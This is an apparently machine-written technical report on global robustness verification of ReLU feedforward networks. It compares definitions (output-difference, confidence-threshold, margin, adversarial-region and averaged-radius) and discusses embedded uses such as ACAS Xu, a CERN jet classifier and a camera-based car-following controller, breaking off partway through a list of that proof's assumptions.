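# Global Robustness Verification of Feedforward Neural Networks and Its Use in Embedded Systems

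## Feedforward networks, adversarial inputs and what a verifier proves

Global robustness verification is the attempt to prove that a small change to a neural network's input, anywhere in the input range, never changes its output much. A verifier is a program that takes a trained network and a precisely stated property, and looks for either a proof that the property always holds or inputs that break it. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that most existing work tackles the narrower question of whether the network's decision stays the same around one chosen input. Global verification builds on the same methods, so it helps to understand the narrower question first.

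### Layers, ReLUs and activation patterns

A feedforward network passes its input through a fixed sequence of layers, with no loops. Each layer is a list of neurons, and each neuron holds a single number. To compute a layer, the network takes weighted sums of the previous layer's values, adds a constant to each sum, and puts each result through an activation function. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, write this as

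Vᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢ Vᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ)

where Vᵢ is the column of values in layer i, Wᵢ the matrix of weights and Bᵢ the column of constants, or biases. ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the activation function max(0, x): it leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. Other activation functions exist, but most verification methods assume ReLU. The weights and biases come from training, in which an optimisation procedure adjusts them until the outputs fit a finite set of examples.

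In a classifier, the last layer has one neuron per class, and the predicted class is the one whose neuron has the largest value. A final softmax function usually rescales these values into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the largest is the network's confidence.

A very small network is enough to show most of what follows. It comes from Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, and has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output. All biases are zero:

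z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

output = z₁ + z₂

The input (0.5, 0.5) gives z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so the output is 1.

A ReLU is on when its input is positive and off otherwise. An activation pattern specifies which neurons are on for a given input. Across all inputs with the same pattern, each ReLU either always copies its input or always outputs 0, so the network computes a single linear function plus a constant. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear, with one piece for each pattern that actually occurs.

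A network with n ReLU neurons has up to 2ⁿ activation patterns, so a verifier that checks them one at a time may have to solve 2ⁿ linear problems. Katz and colleagues studied networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs, which allows about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns. They also showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so probably no algorithm is fast on every network.

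In practice many patterns never occur. In the small network, x₁ + x₂ cannot be negative when both inputs lie between 0 and 1, so the first neuron always copies its input over this domain and is called stable. The second neuron's input, x₁ − x₂, ranges from −1 to 1. A ReLU neuron like this, whose input can be negative or positive over the domain under study, is called unstable. Only unstable neurons require a case split, so two cases remain instead of four. The output is (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁ when x₁ is larger than x₂, and x₁ + x₂ otherwise.

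*Clip-and-Verify* (2025) gives a general worst-case bound of 2^U, where U is the number of unstable neurons. Each neuron that a verifier can show to be stable halves this bound, so much of the engineering in this field goes into showing that neurons are stable.

### Adversarial inputs and local robustness

An adversarial input is a correctly classified input plus a small change that makes the network assign a different class. The usual measure of this change is the largest difference in any single coordinate, and ε denotes the maximum allowed. For images, ε is often so small that people cannot see the change.

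High accuracy on ordinary data does not protect a network against adversarial inputs. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined a standard image classifier that was right on 94.78% of unmodified images. Its accuracy fell to 0% under an attack that could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range. The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the network while training it and use the attacks as further examples. This helps, but attacks still reduce accuracy substantially. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), eleven classifiers from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for attack-resistant models, score between about 70% and 79% on clean photographs and between about 39% and 54% under attack with ε = 4/255.

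Even those lower figures are optimistic. A network is robust on an image only if no harmful change within ε exists, and nobody can try every change. Researchers instead run the strongest attacks they have and count the images on which all of them fail. As Salvatore and colleagues point out, this gives an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack may later succeed on some of those images.

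A proof of local robustness closes this gap for one input. A network f is locally robust at an input x₀, for a given ε, if

for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε: class(f(x)) = class(f(x₀))

where ‖x − x₀‖ is the size of the change. The proof covers every point in the neighbourhood, including those no attack would ever have tried. This is the field's standard exercise. The annual competition for neural network verifiers gives as its typical problem one classifier, one image, one ε and a time limit, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

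Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, named two drawbacks of the local definition early on:

- The proof holds around x₀ and need not carry over to any other point, and there are infinitely many other points.
- Somebody has to choose ε for each x₀. A point deep inside a class ought to tolerate a large change, while near the border between two classes even a tiny one may be acceptable.

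Running more local proofs is not a practical way to fix the first drawback when a network has many inputs. At ε = 0.1, each proof for a two-input network covers a square of side 0.2, so 25 proofs would cover the unit square. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, and covering that input space would take 5⁷⁸⁴ proofs, or roughly 10⁵⁴⁸. Some proofs would also have to fail, because a border between classes would cut through the neighbourhoods they cover. Local proofs for every image in a test set are feasible for some networks, but Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Using Z3 for Formal Modeling and Verification of FNN Global Robustness*, are right that these do not amount to a global analysis.

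### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier either proves the property, finds a counterexample, or returns an inconclusive result. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) codes these outcomes as 1, −1 and 0, respectively. A timeout counts as inconclusive.

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true, and complete if, given enough time, it decides every case. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) instead defines completeness as reporting every true property as true, and notes that terminology varies. Soundness matters more to anyone relying on the result, because an unsound verifier can certify a dangerous network, while an incomplete one may take time without reaching an answer. The competition's scoring reflects this priority. Ladner and colleagues give 10 points for a correct answer of either kind, nothing for an inconclusive one, and −150 for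 a wrong one.

Many verifiers are sound but incomplete because they over-approximate. They compute a set that contains every output the network can produce but may also contain outputs it cannot produce.

Suppose we want to prove that the small network's output never exceeds 2.5. The simplest method bounds each neuron separately. It finds that z₁ lies between 0 and 2 and z₂ between 0 and 1, so the output lies between 0 and 3, and the proof fails even though the property is true. The upper bound is too loose because it adds the maxima of z₁ and z₂, which no single input produces together. For z₁ to reach 2, both inputs must be 1, and then z₂ is 0.

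If a verifier reports a violation on such grounds, it is a false alarm. When the verifier also returns a specific counterexample, the report is easy to check. Fukuda and colleagues describe running the network on that input to see whether the output breaks the property. If it does not, the property may still fail on another input.

Splitting the square into two halves proves the property. The output is 2x₁ on the half where x₁ is larger and x₁ + x₂ on the other, and neither exceeds 2. Complete verifiers split as far as necessary, in principle through every activation pattern, which is why *E-Globe* (2026) describes them as scaling poorly to large networks. Every method for the global property involves the same trade-off between an exact answer that may take too long to compute and a quick one that may be too loose.

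### From one run to two

Global robustness requires a network's outputs to agree closely enough for every pair of inputs x and y in a domain with ‖x − y‖ ≤ ε, rather than only for inputs near a fixed x₀. Some versions limit the change in the output to δ, while others require the same class whenever the network's confidence exceeds a threshold τ. A proof covers all such pairs, including those not in any test set.

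A single run of a program can refute the claim that its output never exceeds 2.5, but no single run can refute global robustness. A counterexample to global robustness is a pair of runs, such as two neighbouring inputs that give outputs of 1.2 and 0.3. A property whose violation can only be shown by two runs of the same system is called a two-safety property, and *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) treats global robustness as one. Refuting local robustness takes only one new run, because the other run, on x₀, is known in advance.

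The second run requires much more computation because the direct approach gives the verifier two copies of the network. This doubles the number of ReLUs and so squares the worst-case number of activation patterns. The larger domain also makes verification harder, because more neurons can be unstable. In the small network near the input (0.8, 0.2), with ε = 0.1, x₁ − x₂ stays between 0.4 and 0.8, so the second neuron is stable and the network computes 2x₁. Over the full square, the same neuron is unstable. Katz and colleagues found global robustness significantly harder to prove than local robustness with their solver, and they gave both of these reasons. *Global Robustness Verification Networks* (2020) likewise identifies complex activation patterns and the large input space as the two obstacles.

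VNN-LIB, the language in which users state properties for most verifiers, originally assumed one network with one input and one output. To check a property that compares two runs, users first had to merge two copies of the network into a single model file. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object to this workaround because it stops solvers from sharing bounds between the copies, and because the merged file is no longer the file that runs on the device. Their new version allows a single query to apply the same network several times.

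### The exact answer for the small network

The global question is how much the output can change if each input changes by at most 0.1. For a network this small, we can work out the answer by hand.

The two linear pieces are 2x₁ where x₁ is larger than x₂, and x₁ + x₂ elsewhere. A single formula covers both:

output = x₁ + max(x₁, x₂)

If two inputs x and y in the square differ by at most 0.1 in each coordinate, the first term, x₁, changes by at most 0.1. Each coordinate of y is at most 0.1 above the matching coordinate of x, so the larger coordinate of y is at most 0.1 above the larger coordinate of x. The same holds with x and y swapped, so the maximum also changes by at most 0.1. Together the two terms change by at most 0.2.

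The network reaches this value. The input (0.5, 0.2) gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, and (0.6, 0.2) gives 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. So for ε = 0.1, the smallest δ for which the property holds is 0.2. A complete verifier should prove the property for δ = 0.2 and return a pair like this one for δ = 0.19.

No sound method can report a bound below 0.2 for this network. Any excess over 0.2 comes from the method's approximations, and it can be large. The output ranges from 0 to 2 over the square, so a method that computes this range exactly but ignores that the two inputs are close together can only bound the difference between the outputs by 2, which is correct but ten times too big. A useful global verifier has to track the difference between the two inputs through every layer.

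### Why the question suits embedded systems

An embedded system is a computer built into a device for a particular job, often with little memory and a modest processor. Such a device could rarely run a verifier itself, but the manufacturer can run the proof once, on any hardware, after training and before the product ships. The proof holds only while the weights stay fixed, because a retrained network is a new function. Even a local property can take hours to prove. Using a 2017 solver, Katz and colleagues studied one of the ACAS Xu networks, which were designed to run on board aircraft. They proved that no class's confidence value changes by 0.03 or more within a distance of 0.018 of one particular input. The proof took 38,161 seconds, over ten hours, run sequentially, and about two and a half hours on five machines. That is far too slow for use in flight but tolerable during development.

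## How global robustness is defined

The most direct way to make local robustness global is to require it everywhere. For a classifier f, a domain D of possible inputs and a maximum change ε, this gives

for all x, y in D with ‖x − y‖ ≤ ε: class(f(x)) = class(f(y))

Hardly any useful classifier satisfies this condition, so researchers have replaced it with weaker ones, and they call nearly all of these "global robustness" too. The weaker conditions protect against different things, so a proof of global robustness means little unless we know which definition it uses.

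### Why the simplest definition fails

On a connected domain, such as the unit square, any classifier that uses at least two classes violates the condition for every ε > 0. A point p of class A can be joined to a point q of another class by a series of steps no longer than ε. The class must change during at least one step, and the two ends of that step lie within ε of each other but have different classes. The argument assumes nothing about the network's layers, training or accuracy, so it applies even to a classifier that is always right.

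We can see this by turning the small example network into a classifier. The class "high" has the network's output as its score, and the class "low" always has a score of 1, so the classifier predicts "high" when the output exceeds 1. The inputs (0.55, 0.2) and (0.45, 0.2) differ by only 0.1 in the first coordinate, but the network outputs 1.1 for the first and 0.9 for the second, so the prediction changes from "high" to "low".

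Athavale and colleagues noted in 2024 that only degenerate networks that give every input the same label satisfy this definition. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024) claims that no non-trivial classifier satisfies it for any non-trivial perturbation. That seems too strong, because the walk works only if the changes add up, as small shifts in pixel values do. If the attacker can only black out the centre of an image, the attack will never change the label from a network that gives those pixels zero weight.

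The walk also fails if the domain has gaps wider than ε. Categorical inputs, such as a person's gender, create such gaps because they have no intermediate values. Athavale and colleagues describe two earlier fairness verifiers that rely on these gaps by splitting the domain by categorical inputs and comparing only pairs within the same part. The class can then depend only on the categorical inputs, which rules out most classifiers of images or sensor readings.

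### Limiting the change in the output

One repair drops classes altogether and looks at a single numerical output, f_ℓ:

for all x, y in D with ‖x − y‖ ≤ ε: |f_ℓ(x) − f_ℓ(y)| ≤ δ

Fukuda and colleagues use this version, with a box as the domain. Their motivating example is a network that controls a car's speed in adaptive cruise control and should give similar commands in similar surroundings. The calculation in the previous section showed that the small network satisfies the condition for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2.

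A network can satisfy a limit on the change in its output even near decision boundaries, because the output can change gradually across them. Every ReLU network on a bounded domain satisfies such a limit for a large enough δ, so the definition is useful only if the smallest such δ is acceptable for the application. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen class the global definition in *Reluplex* as a limit of this kind. The preprint *Global Robustness Verification Networks* argues that no network can satisfy that definition, since inputs near a boundary violate it, but this objection does not apply to a limit on the change in the output.

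Katz and colleagues proposed a global definition partly to avoid choosing a separate tolerance for each input. The drawback is that the region where the network's output changes fastest determines δ for the whole domain.

If the domain is a box, the guarantee extends to larger distances. Two inputs 2ε apart have a midpoint within ε of both, so their outputs differ by at most 2δ. The bound does not shrink for smaller distances, so with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, the outputs for two inputs only 0.001 apart may still differ by 0.2. A Lipschitz constant K limits the output change to K times the input change at every distance. For the small network, K is 2.

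The definition does not require the network's outputs to be correct. A cruise controller that always commands the same acceleration satisfies it for every δ. The definition also treats all output changes of the same size alike, although in a classifier a change of 0.2 may flip the predicted class near a decision boundary and leave it unchanged elsewhere. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen therefore argue that limits on output change do not capture what users want from a classifier.

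### Exempting predictions with low confidence

Definitions of global robustness for classifiers usually allow the predicted class to change at decision boundaries but require confidence to be low there. With two classes whose scores differ by s, the softmax confidence in the higher-scoring class is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so a tie gives 0.5 and a difference of about 1.1 gives 0.75.

Athavale and colleagues introduced a definition of this kind in 2024. In their 2026 paper Athavale and colleagues call it asymmetric, because the threshold τ applies to only one of the two inputs:

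for all x, y in D with ‖x − y‖ ≤ ε and conf(f(x)) > τ: class(f(x)) = class(f(y))

An input with confidence above τ keeps its class under every change of size up to ε. This condition does not constrain the class of an input with lower confidence unless it lies within ε of a confident input.

The 2026 paper adds a weaker, symmetric version, in which only pairs of confident predictions have to agree:

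for all x, y in D with ‖x − y‖ ≤ ε, conf(f(x)) > τ and conf(f(y)) > τ: class(f(x)) = class(f(y))

In the paper's example, a network classifies a dog photograph as "dog" with 95% confidence. After a change to a few pixels, it answers "cat" with 60% confidence. For τ = 0.8, this pair violates the asymmetric definition. The symmetric definition permits it, since nobody acts on the wrong label if the system discards every answer below 80%.

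A classifier with a single input x shows exactly how the two definitions differ. Class 0 has score x and class 1 has score 0, so the decision boundary is at x = 0. Let τ = 0.75 and ε = 1.5.

- Class 0 reaches a confidence of 0.75 at x = ln 3, or about 1.099, and class 1 reaches it at −1.099. Confident predictions of different classes are therefore at least 2.197 apart. Since this is more than 1.5, the symmetric definition holds.
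- The input 1.1 belongs to class 0 with confidence just above 0.75. The input −0.4 is exactly 1.5 away and belongs to class 1 with confidence of about 0.6. The asymmetric definition fails.

The asymmetric version holds once the threshold is high enough. An input must be at least 1.5 from the boundary to be safe, which corresponds to τ of about 0.82. The symmetric version needs a distance of only 0.75 on each side of the boundary, or τ of about 0.68.

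Both definitions allow an attacker to push a confident answer below the threshold, though the asymmetric one requires the class to stay the same. If a system abstains at low confidence, an attacker could use this to make it abstain when it should act, so abstaining has to be safe. The abstention threshold must also be at least as high as the τ in the proof, because the symmetric guarantee does not cover answers accepted at lower confidence.

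The value of τ can also be too low or too high. In a two-class network, confidence is never below 0.5, so τ = 0.5 exempts only exact ties, and the boundary argument applies again. In 2024, Athavale and colleagues reported that a small network trained on law-school records was robust for confidence values above 0.5. A two-class network can pass just above 0.5 only if its confidence rises very slowly away from the boundary, or if the domain contains no boundary. Before relying on such a result, we would want to know how often the network predicts each class. If τ is so high that the network's confidence never exceeds it, the network passes even though the property covers no inputs.

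The other reason is that confidence depends on the scale of the scores. If we multiply both scores in the one-input example by 10, every input keeps its class, but inputs confidently assigned to different classes can be as little as 0.22 apart. The symmetric definition then fails for the same τ and ε. A confidence threshold of 0.75 can therefore select very different sets of inputs in two networks that make identical decisions.

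### Finding the smallest safe margin

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen avoid choosing a threshold in advance. Their verifier, VHAGaR, measures confidence by the margin, which is the score of a class minus the highest score of any other class. For a class c and a set P of allowed perturbations, a margin m is safe if

for all x in D with margin_c(x) ≥ m, and all p in P: class(f(p(x))) = c

VHAGaR computes a lower and an upper bound on the smallest safe margin m. (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen write δ for this margin, which is unrelated to the output change δ above.) If a margin is safe, every larger one is too, so a single number separates the protected predictions from the rest. Athavale and colleagues use binary search to find a similar threshold, the lowest softmax confidence at which their property holds.

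At ε = 0.1, the small network's output can fall by at most 0.2, so a "high" prediction with a margin above 0.2 stays high. A margin below 0.2 does not guarantee this. For example, the input (0.595, 0.2) gives 1.19, a margin of 0.19, but (0.495, 0.2) gives 0.99, which is in the low class.

Besides small changes to every pixel, VHAGaR handles six changes to image features, including brightness, translation and occlusion. One experiment examines how large the margin of a handwritten "2" must be to stop the network from classifying it as a "3" when an attacker blackens a square of 3 by 3 pixels at the centre of the image. This is a targeted variant, which forbids only changes to one particular class. It is useful to a designer who might tolerate a dog being classified as a cat but not as a truck.

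The guarantee does not cover predictions below the margin or perturbations outside P. For example, a proof for occlusion does not cover changes in brightness. The bound also applies to only one class at a time. Like softmax confidence, the margin increases when all scores are scaled up, so its size is hard to interpret without knowing the margins that ordinary inputs reach.

### Ruling out adversarial examples

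Unlike the definitions so far, the one behind the DeepGlobal framework refers to an input's true class. The framework first appeared in the preprint *Global Robustness Verification Networks*, and Sun, Lu and colleagues (2022) published the journal version, *DeepGlobal*. The preprint calls a network globally robust if its input space contains no adversarial example. Whether an input is adversarial depends on its true class, so the definition assumes an ideal boundary, called the oracle boundary, that separates the true classes. The network's predicted class may change at this boundary but should not change where the true class stays the same.

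Nobody has a formula for the oracle boundary between handwritten digits. The preprint substitutes two geometric signs of trouble, each with a threshold that the user sets:

- A small isolated region: a connected area of one class that fits inside a ball of radius less than R.
- A protruding region: an area whose class fills less than a fraction r of the ball around it.

For a network that classifies small images of digits, the preprint uses R = 0.04 and r = 0.2. DeepGlobal can search for such regions because it uses a type of network whose decision regions a program can list.

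These signs give reasonable grounds for suspicion but do not prove an error. A small region may be correct, since some true classes occupy little space, and a large, smooth region may be wrong throughout. Zhang and colleagues later refined the idea into adversarial dangerous regions, which contain the inputs within ε of a boundary point that has a clear meaning to a human. A boundary may pass through an ambiguous scribble, but it is a fault if it passes through an obvious 4. The researchers use an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct its inputs, to produce prototype images that guide the search towards meaningful boundary points. This definition is closer to what people mean by an adversarial example, but it makes a formal proof depend on an informal judgement about which images have a clear meaning.

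### Averaging over a test set

Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, define global robustness as a number. The maximum safe radius of an input is the largest distance within which the network's class stays the same. Their global robustness is the expected value of this radius over a test set T:

R(f, T) = (1/|T|) × the sum of the maximum safe radii of all x in T

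Distance here is the number of pixels that differ. Inputs near a boundary cause no logical problem, because they have small radii and lower the average.

The preprint *Global Robustness Verification Networks* objects that the result depends on the choice of test set and gives no formal guarantee for other inputs. For the one-input classifier above, the safe radius of x under ordinary distance is its distance from 0, so the test inputs 1 and 3 give an average of 2, while 0.1 and 0.3 give 0.2. An average can also hide a small radius, since radii of 1 and 9 have the same mean as radii of 5 and 5. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen raise a related objection to methods that sample inputs, which can show that the smallest safe margin is at least some value but cannot rule out that it is larger.

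These objections seem right to me as a matter of terminology, if "global" is to mean a guarantee over a whole domain.

 The average remains useful for comparing two networks on the same test set.

### Which definitions imply which

The simplest definition is the strongest condition on classes and implies both confidence versions at every threshold. The more useful implications run between the definitions that real networks can satisfy:

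- **Asymmetric to symmetric.** If the asymmetric definition holds for ε and τ, the symmetric one holds for the same ε and every threshold of at least τ. Athavale and colleagues prove this in their 2026 paper, and the one-input example shows that the converse fails.
- **Margin to asymmetric confidence.** A softmax confidence above τ implies a margin above ln(τ/(1 − τ)). If a margin m is safe for every class under changes of up to ε, the asymmetric definition therefore holds for τ = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). With two classes the two conditions are equivalent, apart from ties. With ten they can diverge widely: a margin of 1 means a confidence of 0.73 with two classes, but only 0.23 if nine other classes all score exactly 1 below the winner.
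- **Output difference to margin.** If every class score changes by at most δ, a margin changes by at most 2δ, so any margin above 2δ is safe. The converse fails, because scores may change steeply deep inside a class without affecting the decision.
- **Asymmetric confidence to safe radius.** Every test input with confidence above τ has a safe radius of at least ε. If 90% of the test inputs qualify, the average radius is at least 0.9ε, provided both definitions use the same distance.

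Such relations can settle cases that a verifier leaves undecided. Athavale and colleagues tested a network that recognises human activities from 561 sensor inputs. For ε = 0.01 and τ = 0.6, their tool ran out of memory when checking the asymmetric definition but found a counterexample to the symmetric one. Any network that satisfies the asymmetric definition also satisfies the symmetric one, so the counterexample shows that this network satisfies neither.

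The absence of adversarial examples neither implies nor follows from the two confidence definitions. A classifier whose boundary matches the oracle's has no adversarial examples, but it violates both definitions if its confidence is high right up to the boundary. A network can also satisfy both definitions with its boundary in the wrong place, as long as its confidence is low there.

The output-difference definition suits a controller with a numerical output, such as an acceleration or a steering angle, because there are no classes to preserve. A confidence or margin definition fits better when the controller chooses from a short list of commands, as ACAS Xu does with its collision-avoidance advisories. The symmetric version suits a classifier that can abstain and hand the case to a person or a backup system. If the device must act on every answer, the asymmetric or margin version is safer,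 though predictions below the threshold still lack a guarantee.

### The domain behind the word "global"

Every definition above quantifies over a stated domain, and a "global" proof covers only the inputs in that domain. For the activity-recognition network, Athavale and colleagues use the entire normalised input space, with each of the 561 inputs between −1 and 1. Their domain for ACAS Xu is much narrower. One input ranges from 0.6 to 0.6799, two range from −0.5 to 0.5, and the other two each span only 0.05. If each input can take any value in its scaled range of −1 to 1, this box fills about six millionths of the input space. The result is still global in the technical sense, since it covers all pairs of nearby inputs in the box.

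A domain can also be too large. Most points in the space of all images look like noise, and a proof over that space has to cover them too. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen accept this because a formal description of meaningful images generally does not exist. Their proofs still hold for meaningful images, which are a subset of the domain. But the smallest safe margin may be higher than necessary for those images, and a counterexample may be an image that no camera would produce.

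Two other approaches try to describe realistic inputs directly. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Fijalkow, 2019) defines global robustness over the images that a generative model produces. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes meaningful inputs with probabilistic programs, which are programs that make random choices, and gives statistical guarantees instead of proofs covering every input. Both make the domain more relevant to actual use, but the guarantee depends on how accurately the model represents real inputs, and it does not cover a real image that the model cannot generate.

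The word "global" has another meaning in optimisation, which can mislead readers. *E-Globe* calls its method "ε-global verification", but the property covers only a ball around one nominal input, so this report calls it local robustness. "Global" in that name refers to the lowest value of the safety measure anywhere in the ball, as opposed to a local minimum where a search might stop. The ε is the largest gap the method allows between its upper and lower bounds on that value, and δ is the size of the input change.

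## Why embedded controllers need a guarantee over the whole input space

A neural network in a controller operates under harder conditions than a classifier evaluated on a test set. It receives inputs that no test set contains, its outputs influence its next inputs, and it may act before anyone can check the result. The networks commonly used in the verification literature illustrate these conditions to different degrees, and most are research benchmarks rather than parts of working products.

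### ACAS Xu: a table compressed into networks

ACAS Xu keeps an unmanned aircraft, the ownship, away from another aircraft, the intruder. It issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a turn to the left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. The original design looks up the best advisory in a table of scores for a grid of 120 million encounters. Seven values describe each encounter: the distance between the aircraft, two angles, two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

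The networks exist because this table is too large for certified aircraft computers, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain that the table took up more than 2 GB even after heavy thinning. They estimated that anything under 120 MB would be small enough, and trained a 2.4 MB neural network to approximate the scores.

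The network only approximates the table. Julian and colleagues trained it with a penalty that discourages changes to the best advisory, and one version reproduced between 90% and 94% of the table's turn advisories. In millions of simulated encounters, the network still did better than the table on most safety and operational measures. But a network can perform well on average and still have rare, serious failures.

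Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, describe the version of ACAS Xu that most verification papers use as a benchmark. It has 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation, so each network takes the remaining five inputs. ACAS Xu flew on a NASA aircraft in a 2014 test, but these networks come from an early prototype.

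### Rare encounters and feedback

Bak and Tran tried to prove that the networks prevent collisions, under assumptions that favour the system. The sensors are perfect, the intruder flies straight at constant speed, and the ownship follows every advisory immediately. A failure is a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation.

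Their method starts from every possible failure and works backwards in one-second steps, looking for a permitted starting position that leads there. It rounds the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid before running the network, which keeps the number of cases finite. It then replays any failure it finds on the original system without rounding. The search usually found a real failure in less than a minute.

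Random testing does much worse. Bak and Tran ran a hundred batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters each. Batches averaged about 17 failures when both aircraft were at the same altitude, but only 0.07, or roughly one failure in 21 million encounters, when the aircraft were closing vertically. The tests also missed whole types of failure. In the same-altitude simulations, no failure involved an ownship flying faster than 452 feet per second, while the backward search found one at almost 882.

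These were failures of the whole system, and Bak and Tran were not testing robustness. But sampling can also miss a pair of nearby inputs with very different outputs, because such a pair can be just as rare. A global proof covers the pair however rare it is.

Feedback adds a separate difficulty. Unlike a photo classifier's label, an ACAS Xu advisory affects the input the network receives a second later, because it changes the ownship's heading. In one of the failures, the ownship was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into danger. Checking single inputs and outputs cannot establish that a sequence of advisories is safe, because safety also depends on how the aircraft moves.

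Another failure shows that a robustness guarantee depends on how the definition measures distance between inputs. A few seconds before the near collision, the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn at the moment the angle to the intruder wrapped from −π to π. Both values describe the same direction, directly behind the ownship, but they differ numerically by about 6.28. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the root cause. A global robustness proof with a small ε would not have covered it, because the definition compares only inputs that are numerically close. To cover it, the designers would have to measure angles around the circle or give the network the sine and cosine of the angle.

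Local proofs are also poorly suited to a moving system because they are too slow to run on each input as it arrives, and a proof that no collision will occur in the next three seconds would need inputs that do not exist yet. A global bound is computed before the system enters service and avoids both problems.

### Classifiers on a chip and on the body

The particle classifier comes from CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where detectors produce far more data than anyone can store. A trigger system decides very quickly which collisions to keep, running partly on FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. The classifier takes 16 numbers that describe a jet, a narrow shower of particles, and predicts which of five kinds of particle started it. Physicists cannot review these decisions one by one, and they cannot recover data that the trigger rejects.

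It is less clear whether this particular network is in service. Athavale and colleagues describe it as actively deployed at CERN, but two hardware publications describe its task as a benchmark. *Fast inference of deep neural networks in FPGAs for particle physics* (2018) uses jet classification as the benchmark problem for its design method. *hls4ml* (2025), which describes an open-source platform for putting networks on FPGAs, calls the task with 16 inputs and five classes a common benchmark. Both support the claim that such a network can run on the hardware, but neither shows that this one selects collisions at CERN today, so it is safer to treat it as a realistic benchmark.

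Athavale and colleagues also describe the activity-recognition benchmark as actively deployed, but the details they give are mostly about the technology, not this particular network. The network classifies 561 inputs, derived from body-worn sensors, as one of six activities, such as walking or standing. The technology is increasingly used in healthcare and assisted living, where a wrong label could have serious consequences, and wearable devices have little memory and power. Other researchers trained this network on a public dataset, using a method that pushes many weights towards zero. This tends to make verification easier, so a commercial network for the same task might be harder to verify.

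Only ACAS Xu is a controller in the strict sense. The other two networks do not control what they measure, so the feedback argument hardly applies to them. The case for a global guarantee for them is that a huge number of inputs have never been tested and no person checks each answer.

### A worked example: following another car

Bak and Tran could search the whole loop because a few numbers describe an encounter. A grid of this kind is infeasible for a camera image with thousands of pixel values. Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, avoided this problem by representing the network in the safety proof with a single number, the largest error in its output. Wang, Huang and Zhu (2023) summarised the study in an extended abstract of the same title at IJCAI, an AI conference.

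The example is a simulated car that follows another one. In the simulation's units, the car is safe while the distance between the two stays between 0.5 and 1.9 and its own speed stays between 0.1 and 0.7. The car in front changes its speed at random between 0.2 and 0.6. Every tenth of a second, a camera takes a colour image of 24 by 48 pixels, which amounts to 3,456 input values. A network with three convolutional and two fully connected layers, trained on 100,000 images, estimates the distance from this image. A simple formula then sets the acceleration:

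acceleration = 0.3617 × (estimated distance − 1.2) − 0.8582 × (speed − 0.4)

The network therefore never controls the car directly. It can cause an accident only through an error in its distance estimate, so the safety question is how large an error the formula can tolerate.

A rough calculation gives an upper limit on how much the network can underestimate the distance before the car becomes unsafe. Suppose the car in front holds its top speed of 0.6. The following car eventually settles at the same speed with zero acceleration, and the formula then gives an estimated distance of about 1.67. If the network always underestimates by 0.14, the true distance is about 1.81, which is still safe. If it always underestimates by more than about 0.23, the true distance exceeds the safe limit of 1.9.

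The real tolerance has to be smaller, because the speed of the car in front and the network's error can both change at every step. Wang and colleagues computed it with a control invariant set, which is a set of safe states that the car can never leave once inside, under any permitted disturbance. They found that the car stays safe as long as the distance error remains between −0.14 and 0.14.

The distance error has two sources. Let x be the clean image, x′ the image after a small disturbance, d the true distance and f the network. Then

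f(x′) − d = (f(x′) − f(x)) + (f(x) − d)

The first bracket is the change that the disturbance causes, which a global robustness bound limits. The second bracket is the network's ordinary error on a clean image.

Wang and colleagues allowed each pixel value to change by up to 2/255 of its range. By tracking the differences between two copies of the network, they proved that the estimated distance then changes by at most 0.0568, for every image in the domain. In the notation of the earlier sections, ε is 2/255 and δ is 0.0568, although the paper uses the two letters the other way round. The largest ordinary error in their dataset was 0.0730. The total error is therefore at most

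0.0568 + 0.0730 = 0.1298

which is below the tolerance of 0.14. Under the stated assumptions, the car is safe.

This step requires a global bound because the tolerance of 0.14 applies throughout every drive, and nobody knows in advance which images the camera will take. With local proofs for the images in the dataset, the first term would be known only near those images.

### What the cruise control proof assumes

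The conclusion depends on several assumptions, and not all of them have the status of a proof:

- The ordinary error of 0.0730 is the worst case in a dataset, so a new image could produce a larger one. The margin is thin: the argument fails if the ordinary error ever exceeds 0.0832, which is only 14% more than the largest value observed.
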